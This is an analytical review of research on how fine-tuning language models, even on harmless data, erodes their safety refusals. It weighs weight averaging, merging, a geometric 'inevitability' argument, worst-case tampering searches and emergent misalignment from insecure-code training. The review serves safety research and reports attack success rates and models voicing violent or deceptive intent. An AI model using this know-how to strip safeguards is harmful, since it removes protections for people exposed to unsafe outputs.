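Puzzlingly, the rule as printed should have almost no effect. This analysis is also not in the paper. Each averaging multiplies the original weights' share by η. At η = 0.25, that share falls to 25% after one step, about 6% after two, and 0.25^10, or roughly one in a million, after ten. By the end of an epoch, 75% of the average comes from the current weights and 19% from the weights one step earlier. The average trails the current weights by a mean of η/(1 − η) steps, or a third of a step, so the model should be about as unsafe as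 the one from the default run. Averages that smooth over a long stretch of training use an η much closer to 1, such as 0.999, which trails by about a thousand steps.

A misprint that swapped the two coefficients would not explain the results either. The average would then move most slowly at η = 0.01, so that value should have been the safest of the three, but it was the least safe.

Perhaps the program copies the average back into the model, so that the next update starts from there. If an update would have moved the weights by u, the rule then gives:

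η × old weights + (1 − η) × (old weights + u) = old weights + (1 − η) × u

This is ordinary fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate, reduced by a quarter at η = 0.25, from 2e-5 to 1.5e-5. EMA would then be another gentle setting, and its success would directly support the view that the default settings were at fault. But Kim and colleagues' sweep included learning rates as low as 1e-5, and their best-tuned run still had an ASR of 4.62%. If EMA only lowered the learning rate, the frequency of averaging also shouldn't matter much, because averaging after ten updates still removes a quarter of the movement over those updates. Yet the ASR was 2.70% with averaging at every step and 12.69% with averaging at every tenth.

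The results make more sense if the program mixes in the fixed original weights each time, instead of the old average. Each update can then add one step of movement, but each mixing removes a quarter of the total distance from the original. Even if every update pushed in the same direction, the distance would stop growing at

(1 − η)/η = 0.75/0.25 = 3 steps' worth

Mixing at every tenth update would make the limit 30 steps. The two settings with limits of 3 steps or less have very low ASRs, and all the settings with looser limits have ASRs above 10%. ASR doesn't always rise as the limit loosens, since η = 0.01 has the loosest limit of the five but not the highest ASR.

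Some of the paper's wording supports this version. The conclusion describes momentum applied "to the original model parameters during updates", although the method section describes a separate average that runs alongside training. Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, also fit this version. They were 65.61 with EMA and 32.45 in the default run. Training on Dolly is unlikely to have taught the model that much about misconceptions, so the higher score probably carried over from the original model.

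If so, it is doubtful that the EMA models learned much, since their weights would have moved only three steps' worth in an epoch of 900 steps. They did learn something, judging by the short, plain refusals in the appendix, which resemble Dolly's style more than Llama 2's. It is harder to explain why the run on the obedience set scored 4.62 on MT-Bench and the Dolly run at η = 0.4 scored 3.29, when this version of the method would have kept both very close to the same original model.

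The paper links to no code that would settle the matter. It also gives two values of η for the main result, 0.1 in the description of the set-up and 0.25 in the ablation. The low ASRs are still striking, but a reader who implements the printed rule is unlikely to reproduce them. If the original weights produced the low ASRs, the EMA results would show that a strong pull towards the original model protects refusals, but they would provide little evidence about whether the default settings were poor.

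### Merging after training

The same pull is available without any change to training. One can fine-tune as usual and then blend the finished model with the original:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

At λ = 0.5, the merged model lies halfway between the original and fine-tuned models. Kim and colleagues found that this brought the ASR below 3%, while utility stayed fairly steady. (The paper says "by less than 3%", but the context suggests "to".) That is about as good as EMA, and it takes only a single calculation at the end. Merging is also a cleaner test of the safety basin than random noise, because it keeps the direction fine-tuning took and changes only the distance.

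Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools. They trained each combination of model and task with LoRA and three random seeds, and used the classifier WildGuard to assess the answers to harmful prompts. They chose λ by performance on held-out task data rather than by safety.

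Ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR in every combination of model and task. Merging often brought it back close to the original model's level, and the model kept or improved its gains on the new task. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, helped only a little. Merging also restored much of Llama 3's lost ability to follow precise instructions. These results are stronger evidence than the EMA experiments that a model can keep its refusals while gaining a new skill, because Farn and colleagues measured the skill. However, they did not test jailbreaks, which had drawn the most unsafe answers after EMA.

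Alssum and colleagues are more doubtful about merging. They tested MagMax, which keeps the larger of the changes made to each weight by safety training and later fine-tuning. It reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics from 66.0% to 16.0%, and after fine-tuning on code from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the score on code fell from 20.7% to 14.6%. They suggest that choosing or blending weights after training may be a poor way to balance safety against the new task. Their experiment supports this only for choosing, because they did not test blending with the original model, which makes every change smaller.

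## Late 2025 and 2026: tests and rival explanations

A result in Kim et al. (2025) counts against the view that poor settings alone explain safety erosion. If they did, any harmless dataset should do similar damage under the same settings. Besides Dolly and Alpaca, Kim et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Orca, another general set of instructions and answers. Training on 15,000 Orca examples gave an ASR of 0%, and training on 50,000 gave 0.19%, or one unsafe answer out of 520. Dolly and Alpaca, at about the same two sizes, gave 15.96% and 18.46%. The Dolly and Alpaca figures come from the default run, so the Orca models presumably had the default settings too. The Orca models also scored at least as well on MT-Bench (4.83 and 5.04) as the Dolly and Alpaca models in the same table (3.88 and 4.98).

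The settings that Kim and colleagues call poor therefore did almost no harm with one of the three datasets, Orca. To find out why, they measured each dataset's similarity to a public set of safety examples on a scale from 0 to 1. Orca scored highest, but at only 0.013, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly, and they doubt that such a low similarity explains much. Orca may also contain some refusals or cautious answers, which would help the model keep responding that way.

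### The same questions with different answers

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tests the data's influence in a more controlled way. Researchers at the National Research Council Canada trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 64, which are gentler settings than those of Qi and colleagues, who had used LoRA with a learning rate five times higher and a quarter of the batch size. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, for five epochs per run, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets, and further epochs either raised it more or left it high.

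They then had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and trained it on its own answers. With the same questions and settings, harmfulness ended up only slightly higher than before training, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower. So the process of fine-tuning does little damage by itself. It matters whether the answers are new to the model, perhaps because the model has to change little to make its own answers more likely.

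The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without chat training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from the models learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones, rather than from a loss of refusals. Training on a model's own answers would then do little harm because it doesn't teach the model to follow instructions it wouldn't have followed before. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, harmfulness instead fell below the original model's level. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

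In the repeated runs, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the answers, but a researcher who trained and tested one model would not know where in that range its result fell. Chance variation of that size is unlikely to explain the whole 11-point gap between Kim and colleagues' default and best-tuned runs on Dolly, especially as their sweeps show the same pattern. It could explain the 2-point gap between the best-tuned run and EMA, even if seeds make less difference when the ASR is close to zero.

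### An argument that some loss is inevitable

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reject the idea that better practice could remove the problem. They call the fragility of safety training "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent on curved manifolds". Their argument is mathematical and starts from a definition of loss. Take a set of ideal answers to safety-relevant prompts, and measure how much less probable the fine-tuned model finds them than the original model did. For a small change Δ in the weights, this loss is approximately

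loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers to those prompts respond to each combination of weight changes. If F is large in some direction, a small step that way changes the answers a lot.

The argument then needs three conditions:

1. Nearly all the sensitivity in F lies in a small number of directions.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions, so the first steps look safe.
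3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The number γ (gamma) measures how strongly it does so.

Write g for the first gradient, H for the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and t for training time. Near the start of training, the weights have moved by about

Δ(t) ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

The second condition implies that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, while the third implies that the second term has one that grows with t². The drift into these directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is therefore at least about ½γt². The loss is half the square of this drift, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. This growth with the fourth power of training time would make the damage look sudden even though it builds up smoothly.

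The paper's proof of the fourth-power law has a gap, although the law may still be true. The formula for the loss is an approximation, and the lower bound subtracts an error term of order t³. The theorem covers only small t, where t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

The claim that safety loss is "inevitable" also depends on the conditions. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model gives exactly the ideal answers, though an appendix relaxes this, and that training follows the gradient smoothly, without the noise of small batches. More importantly, they assume the third condition, that fine-tuning bends towards the sensitive directions. They argue that safety must decline if this happens. They never measured γ, because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size, and whether fine-tuning on a given dataset meets the condition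 is an open question.

### What the fourth-power law would mean for training settings

Even if the law holds, it doesn't contradict the cautious claim of Kim and colleagues that poor settings often cause the problem. In plain gradient descent with small steps, training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Halving either one halves t and cuts the predicted loss of safety to a sixteenth. The gain on the new task initially grows only in proportion to t, so the same change would keep roughly half of it. Some loss of safety could therefore be unavoidable, while the settings determined whether it was large enough to notice.

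A small loss in this sense also need not produce any unsafe answers, because it measures the probability of ideal answers, whereas the ASR counts answers that comply. A model whose preference for refusing has weakened slightly will usually still refuse, as the models inside the safety basin did until the ASR jumped.

Yet the law explains the tuned results of Kim and colleagues poorly. They made up for lower learning rates with more epochs. If only the product of learning rate and number of updates mattered, halving the rate and doubling the updates would bring no benefit. At a learning rate of 2e-5, their model also became safer with longer training, which a loss that keeps growing cannot produce, though the law covers only early training. If gentler settings help for the reasons Kim and colleagues give, something other than the product of learning rate and updates must be involved.

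Springer and colleagues did not vary training time or the learning rate, so their experiments cannot test the law directly. They confirmed the first condition by estimating F from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions dominate in every layer. Then they fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers to the AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the mean ratings for the harmless datasets:

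| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their table shows two exceptions. Llama was no less safe after LoRA fine-tuning on the summaries or on the mathematics. The large increases in Qwen occurred with settings that Kim and colleagues would expect to reduce safety, a learning rate of 1e-4 and an effective batch size of 4. Llama was trained with the same batch size but a lower learning rate of 5e-5.

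The researchers also measured how much each model's weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. This score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. That supports the view that direction matters, as earlier comparisons of random and trained directions had suggested. The score uses only the final weights, so it does not show that the gradient turned towards those directions during training.

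### Collapse after 100 examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, which cites Kim and colleagues among the rival explanations, reports the most severe results with harmless data. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra safety training, and used an AI judge to score their responses to Qi and colleagues' harmful prompts. One Llama model, trained on 256 additional safety examples, initially answered none of these prompts, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised its ASR to 85.7%, the highest in the study.

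The study compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. All runs lasted five epochs, but other settings differed between the methods. The table shows the results for the released Llama model, which had an ASR of 6.2% and scored 68.6% on the MMLU exam before fine-tuning.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
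|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5e-5 | 20 | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 5e-5 | 10 | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2e-4 | 32 | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

For ordinary fine-tuning, the study used the learning rate that had already done the most damage to Llama 2 in the experiments of Qi and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. The exam scores suggest that this rate was far too high here. Scores fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 they were close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice exam. The paper describes the early loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of refusals, which is fair, but a careful user would have rejected these models for their exam scores alone. Since the study tested no lower learning rate, it cannot show that the collapse would still happen with better settings.

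Still, the amount of training alone doesn't explain the collapse. With 100 examples and a batch size of 20, five epochs take 25 updates. At a learning rate of 5e-5, a weight can move by at most about 0.00125, roughly fourteen times less than in Kim and colleagues' default run on Dolly. Yet the ASR reached 75%, compared with 16% in that run. The models and tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a short run of large steps on a few repeated examples can evidently do more damage than a long run of smaller ones.

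With LoRA, Llama's ASR was below its starting level after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, likewise found no loss of safety after training the same model with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Its mean harmfulness rating was 1.01 before and 1.00 afterwards. In the 5,000-example run, the exam score dropped by only 3 points, so the erosion of safety cannot be a side effect of general damage to the model. The erosion also depends heavily on the model, since Qwen's ASR rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% under the same treatment. Training settings could still be a cause, because five epochs on 5,000 examples take about forty times as many updates as five on 100, and the learning rate was 2e-4, at which Zhang and colleagues had seen considerably larger losses of safety than at 2e-5.

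ASAM protected Llama only slightly, even at the start. It helped Qwen more at first: after 100 examples, ASR was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it. By 5,000 examples the advantage had disappeared, with ASR at 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% without it. The ASAM runs also made twice as many updates as the ordinary runs because their batches were half the size, so the comparison may understate how much ASAM can protect a model.

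The choice of examples also mattered. Fine-tuning the released Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data gave an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method helped less, and in one case it did worse than random selection. At these settings, picking safer data reduced the damage but did not come close to preventing it.

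### Are the refusals lost or overridden?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* attributes the collapse to a fault in the last layers. On this account, the model still recognises harmful requests, but these layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. The researchers measured the sharpness of each block of weights, meaning how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to whichever change in that block affects it most. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions, while the middle layers had become flatter.

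This could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The calculation uses the gradients of refusal answers, which tend to grow whenever refusals become less probable, whatever the reason. A second experiment has a similar weakness. When the researchers copied the last layer's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the preference for refusal words returned. But the next word depends almost entirely on the last layer's output, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where in the model the damage arose.

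The repair experiments are better evidence that refusals survive in some form. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, fifty were enough. Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing the weights. If so little can bring refusals back, the fine-tuning probably shifted the balance between refusing and answering. That would explain why small weight changes can affect safety so much, and why both the data and the settings matter.

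In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings to find the worst case. For each of 21 open models, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided that the model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by no more than a tenth. Fine-tuning on harmless data still made the models more harmful under this limit, both with LoRA and when training all the weights. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score over the benign runs was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erosion therefore doesn't require settings harsh enough to ruin the model. But this search doesn't show how safe a model could remain under the best settings. Testing that would require a search for the least harmful model among those that had learned the task.

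### Early stopping and lower learning rates after harmful training

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran something close to that reverse search for a related problem. In 2025 other researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it express violent or deceptive intentions on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained the open models with LoRA for one epoch at a batch size of 128 and saved a copy every few updates. They tested each copy on writing insecure code and on completing 240 unfinished sentences, which it could do in ways that expressed bad intentions.

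The open models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid any statistically significant misalignment and still keep at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, stopping that early kept only 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest models, had learned 93% of the task after eight updates in one run and became misaligned only after that. OpenAI's service doesn't give access to copies of the model saved during training, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

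These results support the idea behind Kim and colleagues' work, and they include the measure of task learning that it lacked. But they come from training on insecure code, which is not benign because the training answers contain undisclosed security flaws, so the data themselves teach bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein also compared each model with a second copy trained on secure code and counted only the difference. This subtracts any loss of safety caused by harmless training, which is the effect Kim and colleagues studied.

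Early stopping also has a limit that may apply to harmless data. All twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. Bad advice about patients' safety overlaps directly with what the test measures, so the models could hardly learn to give it without scoring as misaligned. Gentle settings can prevent side effects only if a model can learn the task without them. For most harmless data this should be possible, since summarising a dialogue does not require answering harmful requests. General instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly may be harder, because they train the model to answer every question directly.

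### No repetition of the EMA experiment

None of these later papers repeats the weight-averaging experiment of Kim and colleagues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest, because it cites their work and compares several ways of protecting refusals, but it tests LoRA and ASAM, not EMA. The later papers therefore don't show which version of the averaging rule produced the low ASRs, or whether another team would get the same results.
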